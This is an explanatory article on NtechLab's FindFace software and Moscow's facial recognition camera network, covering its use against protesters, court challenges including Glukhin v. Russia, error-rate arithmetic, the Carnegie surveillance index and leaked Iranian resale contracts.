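# NtechLab and Moscow's facial recognition cameras in the debate on AI surveillance

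## NtechLab, FindFace and the Moscow camera network

NtechLab is a Russian company that makes facial recognition software. The software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces to suggest who the person is. Its main product is FindFace. The city of Moscow uses NtechLab's software, along with that of several competitors, to search video from its public camera network, one of the largest in the world. Police use the network to find wanted criminals and missing people, and have also used it to find people who attended protests. Because of the protest cases, human rights groups and researchers cite Moscow as a leading example of digital authoritarianism.

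Digital authoritarianism is governments' use of digital technology to watch, control or repress their people. The term covers censorship and online propaganda as well as cameras, and applies whether a government builds the tools itself or buys them from a private firm.

### The company

The programmer Artem Kukharenko and the businessman Alexander Kabakov founded NtechLab in 2015, according to Interfax's *Holding company of video analytics developer NtechLab redomiciled to Russia* (2025). OVD-Info's *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022) reports that NtechLab and another Russian firm, VisionLabs, ranked second and third in the world in the best-known comparative test of face-matching algorithms, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. OVD-Info is a Russian group that records political detentions and gives legal help to detainees.

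In 2016 NtechLab released FindFace as an app for the general public. A user uploaded a photograph of a stranger, and the app searched for the same face among the profile pictures on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The Russian business news site The Bell reported in *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology* that a company representative claimed 95 percent accuracy for the app. In June 2018 the company announced that it was closing the service to private users to focus on products for governments and companies.

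NtechLab had received state money three months earlier. Rostec (2018), the state corporation that controls much of Russia's arms industry, announced that it had "acquired the control over NtechLab". Armenpress' *Tycoon Ruben Vardanyan's investment fund acquires shares in Russian artificial intelligence enterprise* reports that Rostec's subsidiary took 12.5 percent and a fund belonging to the Armenian businessman Ruben Vardanyan took 25 percent. Their combined 37.5 percent does not support Rostec's claim of control. The Bell also lists the billionaire Roman Abramovich among the investors.

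NtechLab's present ownership is harder to establish. In April 2025 its parent company completed a move from Cyprus to a special administrative district in the Kaliningrad region, and Interfax reported that the parent's owners are undisclosed. The operating company's accounts name one beneficial owner, Alexander Nazarov, who held more than 25 percent at the end of 2024. In the Russian trade press, www1.ru's *FindFace Multi by NtechLab* (2026) calls the company Rostec's "key asset", while ComNews' *Искусственный интеллект NtechLab помог найти более 8 тысяч преступников в Новосибирской области* (2026) uses the looser term "technology partner", which need not imply any shareholding. Neither term shows how much of NtechLab the state now holds.

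NtechLab has grown quickly. Interfax reports revenue of 1.7 billion rubles for 2024, double the year before. For 2025, www1.ru's *Russian AI developer NtechLab entered foreign markets and earned billions* (2026) gives 2 billion and calls this a 30 percent rise, though the increase from 1.7 billion is about 18 percent. It puts NtechLab's share of the Moscow market at 33 percent. In October 2023 the company's chief executive said its recognition system worked in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. By May 2026, FindFace Multi, the current version for city cameras, was used in 77 regions. The showcase is the Novosibirsk region in Siberia, where the software analyzes video from 1,400 cameras. ComNews reports that it has helped police there detain more than 8,000 people in three years, nearly half of them in the first ten months of 2026. Interfax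 reports that NtechLab has projects in 34 countries. Both the European Union and the United States have imposed sanctions on the company, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider.

NtechLab's managers present the firm as a software supplier that never handles the data. Mikhail Ivanov, then its chief executive, told The Bell that the government does not ask the firm to analyze who attends opposition protests. He said NtechLab supplies programs that find people in video streams and databases, and "none of these streams or databases belong to us".

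### From a camera to an alert

Moscow's video streams belong to the city, whose Department of Information Technologies (DIT) runs the camera system. Footage goes to the Unified Data Storage and Processing Center (ECHD, from its Russian initials). In 2017 the city kept recordings for five days and held about 20 million hours of video at any one time, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow upgrading CCTV cameras with facial recognition capabilities*. Artem Ermolaev, then head of DIT, said it had proved "impossible to process such volumes of data by police officers alone". More than 15,700 employees of city departments and law enforcement agencies have access to the video, according to *City Video Surveillance System* on ICT.Moscow, the city's technology portal.

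ICT.Moscow's *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System* describes how the software works in two stages. First, a detector marks every face in a frame. Then a recognition algorithm converts each face into a "unique digital code", a row of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Developers train such a network on many photographs, often of famous people, until it gives similar codes for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar codes for pictures of different people. The software compares two faces by measuring how close their codes are, and it produces a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100 percent. Yuri Malkov, a developer of recognition algorithms, stressed to OVD-Info that the answer is "not a binary yes or no".

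People can easily mistake a score of 78 percent for a 78 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the program searched and whether the right person was among them.

For live recognition, the program compares faces passing a camera with a watch list of pictures supplied by the police. If a match scores above a threshold chosen by the operators, the system alerts the police. The Bell reports that officers received these alerts on smartphones during trials in 2018.

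Retrospective recognition searches stored footage or photographs. An officer may look for a known face in the archive, or take an unknown face from the footage and look for a match in a database. In a 2019 note cited by OVD-Info, the Moscow police wrote that PARSIV, the system's video-analysis module, shortens the time needed to go through a video archive and lets officers find people through the cameras at the entrances of apartment buildings. OVD-Info found that police compared faces with photographs from passports, some of them no longer valid, and from the city's social cards. A watch list contains people the police already want, whereas passport files cover most of the adult population, so a retrospective search can identify someone nobody had been looking for.

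It is unclear how high a match score must be before police may act on it. Ekaterina Abashina, a lawyer with the digital rights project Roskomsvoboda, told OVD-Info that she knew of no precise figure that would justify further inquiries or a charge. OVD-Info saw scores of about 78 percent in case papers from Moscow and Nizhny Novgorod.

Moscow says it connects algorithms from four vendors to one detector. The vendors include NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian, whose FaceSDK software goes back to researchers at a Moscow State University laboratory. DIT has said that all four algorithms process every video stream at the same time and that "a special formula" then combines their results, as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022). If DIT's description is right, proof that the city's system identified someone does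 not prove that FindFace did. Some of the screenshots that OVD-Info collected do show an algorithm's name at the bottom, which gives more evidence of which one was involved.

The city also makes a legal distinction between matching images and identifying people. ICT.Moscow maintains that the recordings contain no personal data and that the software "does not identify a citizen", since it only measures how well one image matches another. On this view, identification begins when a police officer attaches a name. In *Russia* (2021), Human Rights Watch objected that the authorities were expanding the technology with no regulation, oversight or data protection.

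### Why a small error rate produces many false alerts

A false match occurs when the program gives a high score to pictures of two different people. Even a rare error adds up in a big city. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million faces pass the cameras in a day and 100 of them belong to people on the watch list. At a low threshold, the system recognizes 90 of the 100 and wrongly raises an alert for one in 1,000 of the other passers-by. At a high threshold, it makes that error for only one in 100,000, but it misses more of the people the police want.

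| Invented example: one day, one million faces | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people recognized, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 8% | about 86% |

At the low threshold, an officer who stops someone because of an alert has the wrong person eleven times out of twelve, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent face in a thousand.

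The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watch list, because the program compares every face with every entry. With a million faces a day and a list of 50,000 photographs, it makes 50 billion comparisons a day. To keep false alerts down to 1,000 a day, it can err only once in 50 million comparisons. The same arithmetic applies to a search through passport photographs. Anton Maltsev, a computer vision specialist, told OVD-Info that police can improve their chances of a correct match by using phone billing records to compare a face only with the tens of thousands of people who were in the area, rather than the millions who live in Moscow.

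Real systems can raise far fewer false alerts than the invented one. In a London trial by Britain's railway police, the software scanned half a million faces and raised only one alert, which was false, according to CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026). But the trial cost more than £320,000 and found no wanted people. The count alone doesn't show whether the software missed any or none walked past.

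Rostec (2026) claims that FindFace Multi is more than 99.9 percent accurate. If the remaining tenth of a percent were false alerts on passers-by, the error rate would match the low-threshold column of the table. But the figure may well describe something else, such as accuracy on pairs of clear photographs, and nobody can calculate the number of false alerts from it without knowing the threshold and the length of the watch list.

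Moscow's own results for 2021 suggest that most matches did not lead to a detention. ICT.Moscow reports that the algorithms identified more than 29,800 people from the wanted list (it prints "29,800 thousand", which would exceed the city's population) and that police detained 7,000 of them. The other outcomes it lists, such as missing people found, add about 3,100. Some of the remaining matches may have been false, and some people may have left before an officer arrived.

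### Growth of the network since 2017

Moscow began its video surveillance project in 2011 and added face recognition in 2017. OVD-Info writes that the city connected more than 3,000 cameras to the recognition system in September 2017. The Bell reports that the first test used 1,500 cameras and that the city first used them during a June 2017 protest led by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Early results were modest. A trial with 1,000 courtyard cameras, which started in August 2017, had led police to 90 people by mid-2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Police Detain Hundreds in 2 Years With Facial Recognition* (2019).

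The authorities tested the technology on large crowds at the 2018 football World Cup. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that, according to a vice president of the state-owned Sberbank, a pilot project in the Moscow metro shortly before the tournament used a watch list of about 50,000 photographs and led to 42 detentions at four stations in a month. For the tournament itself, the organizers connected about 500 cameras to NtechLab's FindFace Security, including ordinary city cameras and new ones at stadiums and in the metro. Police detained about 180 people in several cities with its help. Both tournament figures come from Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, which had bought into NtechLab that spring and had an interest in the trial's success. The trial is still firmer evidence about the company than most of what followed, because Chemezov named FindFace as the system in use.

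In April 2019 the city's information technology minister, Eduard Lysenko, said that the number of cameras with face recognition would rise from 1,500 to 105,000 by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow's CCTV network to deploy facial recognition to 70 times more cameras*. That September DIT ordered $4 million of recognition technology from a subsidiary of the conglomerate AFK Sistema, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. The city says the 105,000 cameras have been connected since the beginning of 2020.

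The metro has its own recognition system, Sfera, which the transport department operates rather than DIT, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow metro biometric payment system hits 320000 users amid surveillance fears*. The metro had 5,000 working recognition cameras in 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow to Expand Metro Facial Recognition Network* (2021). The city then set aside more than $10 million for new ones and named 85 stations in the tender, according to The Star's *Moscow to expand metro facial recognition network* (2021). Sfera has since spread to transport hubs in 60 regions. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, credited it with more than 30,000 detentions of wanted people nationwide in a year, according to Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц* of August 2026. In Moscow, Sobyanin said, face recognition has led to the detention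 of more than 18,600 wanted people and helped find over 2,300 missing people since 2021, according to *Собянин представил Путину ИИ-сервисы, помогающие управлять мегаполисом* from the city news agency, Агентство «Москва».

Published figures for the size of the network range from a few thousand cameras to more than 300,000, mainly because some count every camera and others only those with face recognition. *Surveillance of the population*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), gives a total for Moscow in 2024 "with one third connected to a facial recognition system", a widely repeated statement that confuses the two counts. A third of Moscow's cameras would be about 77,000, fewer than the city had reported years earlier, so the phrase probably refers to the million or more cameras in Russia as a whole. The two totals for 2026 differ by nearly 40,000. Dmitry Sablin, a member of the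 national parliament, gave the higher one in Агентство «Москва»'s *Более 120 новых камер видеонаблюдения будет установлено в Филимонковском районе*, and a director of a camera company gave the lower one in Крачун's *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями* (2026).

| Date | Cameras | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | over 3,000 | face recognition only | OVD-Info |
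| October 2017 | 170,000 | all cameras | Biometric Update |
| April 2019 | 1,500 | face recognition only | Biometric Update |
| June 2019 | almost 175,000 | all cameras, planned for that year | The Moscow Times |
| From early 2020 | 105,000 | face recognition only | ICT.Moscow |
| April 2023 | over 213,000 | all cameras | ICT.Moscow |
| July 2024 | about 230,000 | all cameras | EUAA |
| Mid-2026 | over 325,000 | all cameras | Агентство «Москва» |
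| August 2026 | over 287,000 | all cameras | Крачун |

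## Court cases, campaigns and detention counts in Russia

### The Popova lawsuits

In 2019 the activist Alyona Popova sued the Moscow police, DIT and the regional office of the state communications regulator. With a lawyer from the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, she asked a Moscow court to ban facial recognition in the city's video surveillance system and to have her biometric data deleted. Her lawyer argued that the defendants violated her rights every day simply because she lived in Moscow and went to public places.

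According to Interfax's *Court declines suit against Moscow authorities contesting legality of facial recognition system*, the city answered that its cameras also help find snow outside apartment buildings, overfilled garbage cans and broken swings. A DIT official, Natalya Adriyanova, told the court that the department had not used the system on Popova and held no data on her: "we don't have a database to delete her from". The judge dismissed the suit on 6 November 2019. Human Rights Watch explains that the court largely accepted DIT's argument that it only matches images while the police attach the names, and ruled that the images are not personal data. This left Popova with little to challenge, because the police, who hold the names, do not open their procedures to scrutiny.

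Popova sued again in January 2020, with the politician Vladimir Milov, over an authorized rally of at least 20,000 people that both had attended on 29 September 2019. According to Human Rights Watch's *Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged*, they said that everyone there had to walk through metal detectors with eye-level cameras. They asked the court to ban facial recognition at rallies and order the collected data deleted. Their lawyer, Kirill Koroteyev of the legal network Agora, said that a DIT representative confirmed at a hearing that the city had used the technology at the rally. That is hard to reconcile with Adriyanova's statement two months earlier that DIT does not carry out surveillance on citizens, though the account of the hearing comes from the plaintiffs' side. The court ruled the use legal and dismissed the case in March. Popova and Milov then applied to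 the European Court of Human Rights, adding the claim that facial recognition at an opposition rally discriminates against people for their political views.

Amnesty International supported the second suit. In *Russia: legal challenge to 'intrusive' facial recognition technology* (2020), it argued that the technology monitors people in bulk without individual suspicion, and that Russia's authorities, who had a record of abuse and no outside oversight, would use it for reprisals against protesters. It also argued that people who expected to be recognized would stay at home. Amnesty wanted no facial recognition in law enforcement until governments and manufacturers had shown that it complies with human rights law. This would require proof from companies such as NtechLab, although the statement does not name any manufacturer.

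Fifteen months later Amnesty was calling for an outright ban. Its *Russia: Police target peaceful protesters identified using facial recognition technology* (2021) reports that police visited dozens of people at home in the days after a rally for Alexei Navalny on 21 April 2021. They included three journalists whose employers confirmed that they had been at the rally on assignment. Amnesty's Moscow director, Natalia Zviagina, said that until then the main risk had been a beating or arrest at the rally itself.

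The city's 2019 defense also succeeded in these protest cases. In May 2021 the Moscow City Court relied on it to uphold a fine against a man accused of attending the April rally. But OVD-Info found a case in which an officer of the police Center for Combating Extremism testified that DIT had sent the April footage and a list of potential protesters. If that testimony is accurate, DIT did much more than compare pictures.

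### Leaked footage and the call for a moratorium

In the summer of 2020, Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old Roskomsvoboda volunteer, answered an advertisement for access to Moscow's facial recognition cameras. *Face for sale* (The Star, 2020) reports that she paid 16,000 rubles and sent in a photograph of herself. She received a report of where 79 cameras had supposedly recorded her over the previous month. Human Rights Watch reports that 71 percent of it was correct, which would mean about 56 correct sightings and 23 of somebody else if each camera counts once.

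Because Kuznetsova knew where she had been, the test is a rare outside check on the system's matches. An error rate of 29 percent is compatible with high accuracy on pairs of clear photographs, since the program could confuse her face with any other in the city. The test does not show how often the software missed her when a camera filmed her, or which supplier's algorithm made the matches.

Two police officers pleaded guilty over the sale. The court fined them 10,000 and 20,000 rubles, roughly the price of one search, and closed the case. Roskomsvoboda documented at least seven Moscow residents whose data was on sale that year. DIT told the journalist Umberto Bacchi that illegal access was rare and that it referred reports of it for investigation. Kuznetsova sued to pause the system until there were clear rules. The authorities replied that she had given the sellers her photograph herself,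 and OVD-Info concludes that the suit did not change their position. Her lawyers said that the city may keep footage for only two to five days, but OVD-Info cites a limit of 30 days for cameras in crowded places, so at least part of a month-long record of someone's movements could have been within the rules.

Roskomsvoboda's *Campaign against facial recognition* demands a moratorium, public oversight of access to the data and heavier penalties for leaks. It accepts that searching for missing children and fighting crime are legitimate aims. The moratorium would cover people who have committed no offense and have not consented. In practice that would end live recognition, because the software has to process every passing face to find the wanted ones. The campaign warns that error rates reach 35 percent for some groups but gives no source.

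Individual mistakes are better documented. In October 2020 police in the metro detained, searched and fingerprinted Sergey Mezhuyev after a false match. He said the system had compared him with a rough composite sketch of a suspect. A month later a guard at a shopping mall stopped Anton Leushin as a supposed thief, and Leushin spent six hours under interrogation before he could prove his alibi. Human Rights Watch, which describes both cases, does not say who ran the mall's system, so the second error may not involve the city network.

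In June 2024, a group called RKS Global published a broader survey, *State of Surveillance*. According to heise online's *SORM & Co*, it covers facial recognition alongside SORM, Russia's system for intercepting phone and internet traffic, and ranks Russia among the pioneers of online surveillance. Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial recognition surveillance system* adds that several public schools had installed facial recognition, and that the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall had renewed the argument for its security benefits. Kennedy and Perala (2024), in *Secretive group details Russia's biometric surveillance apparatus in new report*, found that the survey was apparently well sourced but that its origin was unclear, since RKS Global names none of its members.

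### Counting the detentions

OVD-Info recorded at least 454 "post factum" detentions in 2021, its term for detaining people after a protest for having taken part. Of these, 363 followed the rally of 21 April. In 2018 it had counted 219, mostly of one or two people per event. The 2021 figures include cities besides Moscow. Officials put the April turnout in Moscow at about 6,000, so even if all 363 people had protested there, they would have made up only about 6 percent of the crowd.

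There is good evidence that police used facial recognition in many cases to find people they detained days after rallies. Police have long picked out activists they know by sight from footage, so a later detention does not by itself prove that software was used. OVD-Info inferred its use from the number of detentions and the obscurity of the people detained. Of 164 people who contacted OVD-Info after the April rally and had been told of photographs or video of themselves, only 37 had ever been detained at an earlier protest. Some officers also told detainees that facial recognition had been used. Sergei Obukhov, a Communist member of parliament detained in the metro that September, was shown a phone with a frame of video beside an old photograph of him. A few case files contained similarity scores or mentioned PARSIV. The evidence does not show how many people were found with the technology,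 because police can also identify unknown protesters through tips, social media posts and phone records.

Court papers rarely show whether police used facial recognition. OVD-Info found mentions of it or something like it in only six first-instance rulings under the protest article in 2021, and in four of those the defense had raised it. Seven more rulings mentioned PARSIV. Police usually wrote that they had identified the person through "investigative activities", or that an officer had recognized the face, without further detail. OVD-Info suspects that police avoid naming the technology because its legal basis is doubtful. Russia's Constitutional Court has held that investigative activities are for crimes, and taking part in an unauthorized rally is normally an administrative offense. Police have occasionally lost a case because they left out how they identified someone. One Moscow judge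 sent back the papers in a woman's case because they did not explain how anyone had identified her, and showed only that "passers-by are walking on the sidewalk".

The file of Dmitry Ivanov, who ran a student protest channel on Telegram, is unusually explicit. It records that PARSIV established his attendance at a rally on 23 January 2021, with a similarity score of 77.87 percent for a picture of him in a medical mask. A judge could weigh that score only by knowing how often strangers score as high with the same algorithm. If one stranger in a million did, a search of ten million passport photographs would turn up about ten wrong people, while a comparison with Ivanov's photograph alone would almost never be wrong by chance. The file does not make clear which kind of search the police ran, but they may have started with Ivanov's name, since he was already a known activist.

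For the Reuters investigation *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech* (2023), Lena Masri reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also began using the system to detain people before protests. They preventively detained at least 141 people that year, according to OVD-Info, typically in the metro on public holidays or after the military draft was announced. Masri interviewed 29 people stopped in this way. All but one understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and none was charged. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in a square with a poster reading "Peace to Ukraine", was detained twice in one day and again in June, August and September.

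These preventive detentions are much better documented. OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) quotes Moscow court decisions in which officers describe alerts from the metro's Sfera system. In one, a Sfera operator texted police that a woman on the system's list for taking part in a rally had entered Novoperedelkino station. In another, the alert came at 19:44 and police detained the man on the platform at 19:46. The decisions show that Sfera recognised people in real time and had protesters on its watch list, which the 2021 files mostly do not show. Detainees had filed 18 lawsuits over Sfera by the end of 2022, and in every case known to OVD-Info the first-instance courts refused to find the detention unlawful.

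*The stalker state* also gives a total of at least 595 known cases of facial recognition against dissenters. This is the sum of 454 and 141, so OVD-Info appears to have counted every post factum detention of 2021 as a facial recognition case, although in its earlier report it had direct signs of the technology in only some of them. The total is best read as the number of detentions in which facial recognition was likely used.

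Later years are poorly documented. EUAA, drawing on interviews from October 2025, reports that police detained several people who had attended Navalny's funeral in March 2024, reportedly after identifying them from surveillance footage or online videos. It also says that 50,000 cameras in St. Petersburg had an "ethnicity recognition" function by August 2025. It gives no count of protest detentions for 2025, and the official totals published in 2026 do not list protesters separately. A low count would be hard to interpret, since people who expect the cameras to recognize them may stop protesting.

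### Glukhin v. Russia

Of these cases, only Nikolay Glukhin's led to an international ruling on Moscow's system. On 23 August 2019 he rode the metro with a life-size cardboard cutout of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police anti-extremism unit found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel and within two days had his name and address. A week after the ride, officers arrested him at a metro station and, by his account, told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 rubles, about €283. Russian law requires advance notice of a solo demonstration that uses a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided the cutout was one because it had a prop.

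In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted on circumstantial evidence that the police had used facial recognition to identify Glukhin. He could not prove it, because Russian law does not require the police to record its use, and the Russian government did not answer the judges' question about it. The Telegram pictures contained nothing that named him, and nobody offered another explanation for how quickly he was identified. The government had also cited a decree on metro cameras that detect "target persons", and the judges read this as an implicit admission. They also relied on OVD-Info's report about other protesters.

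This was a fair way to treat a claimant when only the state knew the answer, but the finding is weaker as historical evidence. Police could also identify an activist in two days through an informant or a search of social media, and because the Court relied on OVD-Info, its judgment does not independently confirm OVD-Info's conclusions. It is also unclear how live recognition, which works from a watch list, could have identified Glukhin when the government said he was on no list of wanted persons. Either the metro's watch list was wider than the official wanted list, as the Sfera documents of 2022 suggest, or the police found him some other way.

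The Court unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and to freedom of expression, and awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. It strongly doubted that Russian law was adequate, because the law did not limit who could be targeted or for what offenses. The judges held that facial recognition requires a high level of justification, with the highest level required for live recognition, and that a peaceful protest by one man who had failed to give notice fell far short of that standard.

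The judges expressly declined to rule on whether police facial recognition is acceptable in general. In her 2024 paper *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito criticizes them for this, arguing that they never asked whether the technology is by its nature incompatible with the right to private life and paid too little attention to the fact that live recognition scans everyone who walks past. A government with detailed rules and a serious crime to investigate could still use the technology. The Court's defenders can reply that it decides the case before it, and that Glukhin's case was too easy to settle harder ones.

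The judgment has had no practical force in Russia. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022. It is still legally bound by rulings about earlier events, including this one, but OVD-Info notes that it has refused to comply.

### The official case for the cameras

Moscow officials defend the system by citing its results against crime. The mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, credits Sfera with 30,000 detentions in a year, though that figure is nationwide. He also cites falling crime. In August 2026 he said that car thefts in the city had fallen 47-fold, according to Москва 24's *Собянин заявил, что число угонов автомобилей в Москве снизилось в 47 раз* (2026). In late November he told Вести.ru that burglaries had fallen 60-fold, partly thanks to AI.

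President Vladimir Putin has endorsed the claim, though more briefly than the headlines imply. At an AI conference on 26 November 2026, Sobyanin told him that the cameras had reduced crime by a factor of tens. Lenta.ru's *Путин объяснил снижение преступности в Москве* (2026) reports that Putin agreed the system "helps a lot, really". He gave no figure of his own. Sobyanin had been more careful in August, when he was leading United Russia's election list. According to Вести.ru, he gave the main credit to the police and said that they could not have managed in a city of Moscow's size without the technology.

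Amnesty wrote in 2020 that surveillance of public assemblies appeared to be the system's primary purpose. The detention figures, if roughly right, count against that claim. The city reported 7,000 detentions of wanted people in Moscow in 2021, while OVD-Info counted 454 protest-related detentions made after the event in the whole country. Judging by these numbers, the system seems to be used mostly to catch wanted people. That does not make the protest detentions lawful, and a few hundred of them may be enough to deter many thousands of people from protesting.

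The crime figures are harder to credit to the cameras, because better car alarms, a move from burglary to online fraud, and changes in how police record offenses could each produce a large fall. The simplest check would be when the fall happened. If burglaries had already fallen sixfold before the city added facial recognition in 2017, only the remaining tenfold fall could be due to facial recognition and everything else that changed afterward. A better test would compare districts whose cameras had been connected with similar districts still waiting during the gradual rollout between 2017 and 2020. It would have to separate the effect of facial recognition on crime from that of ordinary cameras, and check whether thieves had moved to the next district. For the detentions, researchers would need to know how many of the same people police used to catch without the system.

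DIT and the police have the data for such a study. In 2020, Human Rights Watch asked the government to publish verifiable statistics on the system's performance. Spending on surveillance is large enough to justify the effort. Russian agencies spent 30.7 billion rubles ($330 million) from 2022 to August 2023 on storing surveillance video alone, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

### Whose software made the match?

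Almost none of this evidence shows that NtechLab's software, rather than another company's, found a particular protester. Contracts that Masri found on Russia's state tender website identify Synesis, a Belarusian company under Western sanctions for its role in suppressing protest, as the fourth supplier in the city's system, alongside NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian. In 2021 the city named only the three Russian firms as suppliers for the metro. An NtechLab spokesperson told Masri that the metro no longer used the firm's technology as of 2022, and cited a non-disclosure agreement when asked about the rest of the city.

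| Evidence | System | Link to a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| About 180 detentions at the 2018 World Cup | Stadium, metro and city cameras | The head of Rostec named FindFace |
| Glukhin's arrest, 2019 | Telegram pictures and metro cameras | None in the judgment |
| Ivanov's case file, 2021 | City system (PARSIV) | The file names an algorithm, but OVD-Info does not report which |
| 363 detentions after the April 2021 rally | City cameras and other sources, in several cities | An algorithm's name on some screenshots |
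| 141 preventive detentions, 2022 | Mainly the metro (Sfera) | The transport department named VisionLabs |

If the NtechLab spokesperson's statement is true, the 2022 detentions, which have the clearest record of live recognition, probably did not involve the company's technology. The transport department announced that Sfera uses VisionLabs' technology, but a VisionLabs executive said he knew of no use of it in the metro beyond fare payment.

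Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation wants sanctions on the heads and founders of NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian because they supplied a system that police use against activists. That charge depends on what the firms sold and what they knew about its use, so it does not require tracing an individual match. NtechLab says the customer runs the software independently. Showing that FindFace led to a particular person's arrest would require the match record, with the score from each algorithm. The city's rules require a log of every access to stored footage, but it is not publicly known whether Moscow's Department of Information Technologies (DIT) also keeps the separate scores.

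## What the Carnegie index and leaked contracts show about NtechLab's reach

NtechLab says it has projects in 34 countries. The AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, the best-known public record of which governments use AI for surveillance and which companies supply them, links NtechLab to only one country, Russia. Steven Feldstein compiled the index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Leaked documents have since shown that FindFace had spread further.

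### How Feldstein built the index

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) draws on public sources about 176 countries. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news articles, company websites, academic papers and reports by campaign groups, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They sorted these sources into three tiers: major international newspapers and magazines first, national media second, and blogs and other web articles last. They counted sources in the last tier only if several agreed.

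The index records whether a country has any of three kinds of system: "smart city" or "safe city" platforms, which send data from cameras and other sensors to a command center; facial recognition; and smart policing, in which software analyzes crime data and sometimes predicts offenses. Each entry is yes or no, so a small trial in one city counts the same as Moscow's whole network. Feldstein decided against a graded scale because so little was known about how governments used these systems that the scores would have reflected the researchers' biases. The index also doesn't separate lawful from unlawful use.

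At least 75 countries had one of the three, and 64 had facial recognition. Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 percent of liberal democracies, 41 percent of each of the two middle groups, and only 37 percent of closed autocracies, the least democratic of his four groups.

The gap between democracies and autocracies depends on a few countries. The index lists 20 liberal democracies and 10 closed autocracies with AI surveillance. Given the percentages, the totals are about 39 and 27. If four more closed autocracies had such systems and kept them secret, the gap would disappear. Secrecy is likely to be more common where there is no free press, and Feldstein left out several countries, including Belarus and Turkmenistan, because he had only anecdotal evidence for them. It is safer to conclude that AI surveillance was common under every kind of government.

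Feldstein argues that the most important factor in whether a government will use the technology for repression is the quality of the country's governance, meaning its human rights record, the rule of law and independent institutions. This is plausible, and the failure of Popova's lawsuits in Moscow fits it. But the index contains no data on abuse, so it can't be used to test the claim. It does record which countries have the technology, and Feldstein found that military spending predicted this better than type of government did. Forty of the 50 countries that spent most on their armed forces had AI surveillance.

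### Russia's entry, and the entries without NtechLab

Russia's row has a mark for all three kinds of system and for both Chinese and American technology. It lists five companies: NtechLab, the Chinese firm Huawei, the American firm Cisco, the Russian voice recognition firm Speech Technology Center, and Analytical Business Solutions. It doesn't match companies to systems, so it doesn't show that NtechLab's software runs in Moscow. It also omits VisionLabs and Tevian, whose algorithms the city also uses. Feldstein warns that his company lists are incomplete.

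NtechLab appears in no other row. Huawei supplies at least 50 countries, far more than any other company. Japan's NEC supplies 14 and IBM 11. The camera maker Hikvision appears in 15 rows, from Myanmar and Zimbabwe to Britain and the United States. The Chinese face recognition company SenseTime appears only in the row for Mongolia. Another Russian firm, Speech Technology Center, appears in more rows than NtechLab because it is also listed under Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

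These counts partly measure publicity. Huawei posts case studies of its safe cities online, while Feldstein notes that other companies keep their documents private. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,300 items in Feldstein's bibliography and could confirm an international AI deal in only 313. Some of the rest may describe surveillance that involved no foreign supplier, which would be good evidence for the index but not for a count of exports.

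*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) finds AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, up from 75 in the 2019 edition. Part of the rise comes from adding social media monitoring, which the update finds in 38 countries. Facial recognition alone rose from 64 countries to 78. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022), an essay on the update, classes 52 of the 97 as democracies. There seems to be no later edition, since in February 2026 the data repository still offered the June 2022 version and Carnegie's own page still presented the one from 2019.

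The essay also gives reasons to think that an installed surveillance system may not be effective. Pakistan's government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, and total crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater".

### The Iranian contracts

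The 2019 index lists only Hikvision for Iran. In August 2019, a month before Feldstein published the index, NtechLab had licensed FindFace to an Iranian start-up, Rasad Intelligent Technologies (Rasadco), as a "systems integration partner". The contract stayed secret until March 2026, when *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) described it and several resale contracts, all from a leak of Russian and Iranian company documents. Abdelilah and Métézeau led the investigation for Forbidden Stories, an organization that continues the work of threatened or murdered journalists.

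Rasadco merged into another company, Kama, whose head belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the armed force that led the crackdown on protesters in January 2026. Kama then sold FindFace inside Iran. (Abdelilah and Métézeau date the merger to about 2021 but have Kama selling a license in November 2020, so the order of events is not quite clear.)

| Date | Buyer | Price, in euros at the time | What the buyer got |
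|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | BPO, an IT supplier | 4 billion rials (€80,000) | Searches of recorded images and video, with no built-in limit on the number of faces |
| 2020 | Sharif University of Technology, Tehran | Not reported | Two contracts for "surveillance" |
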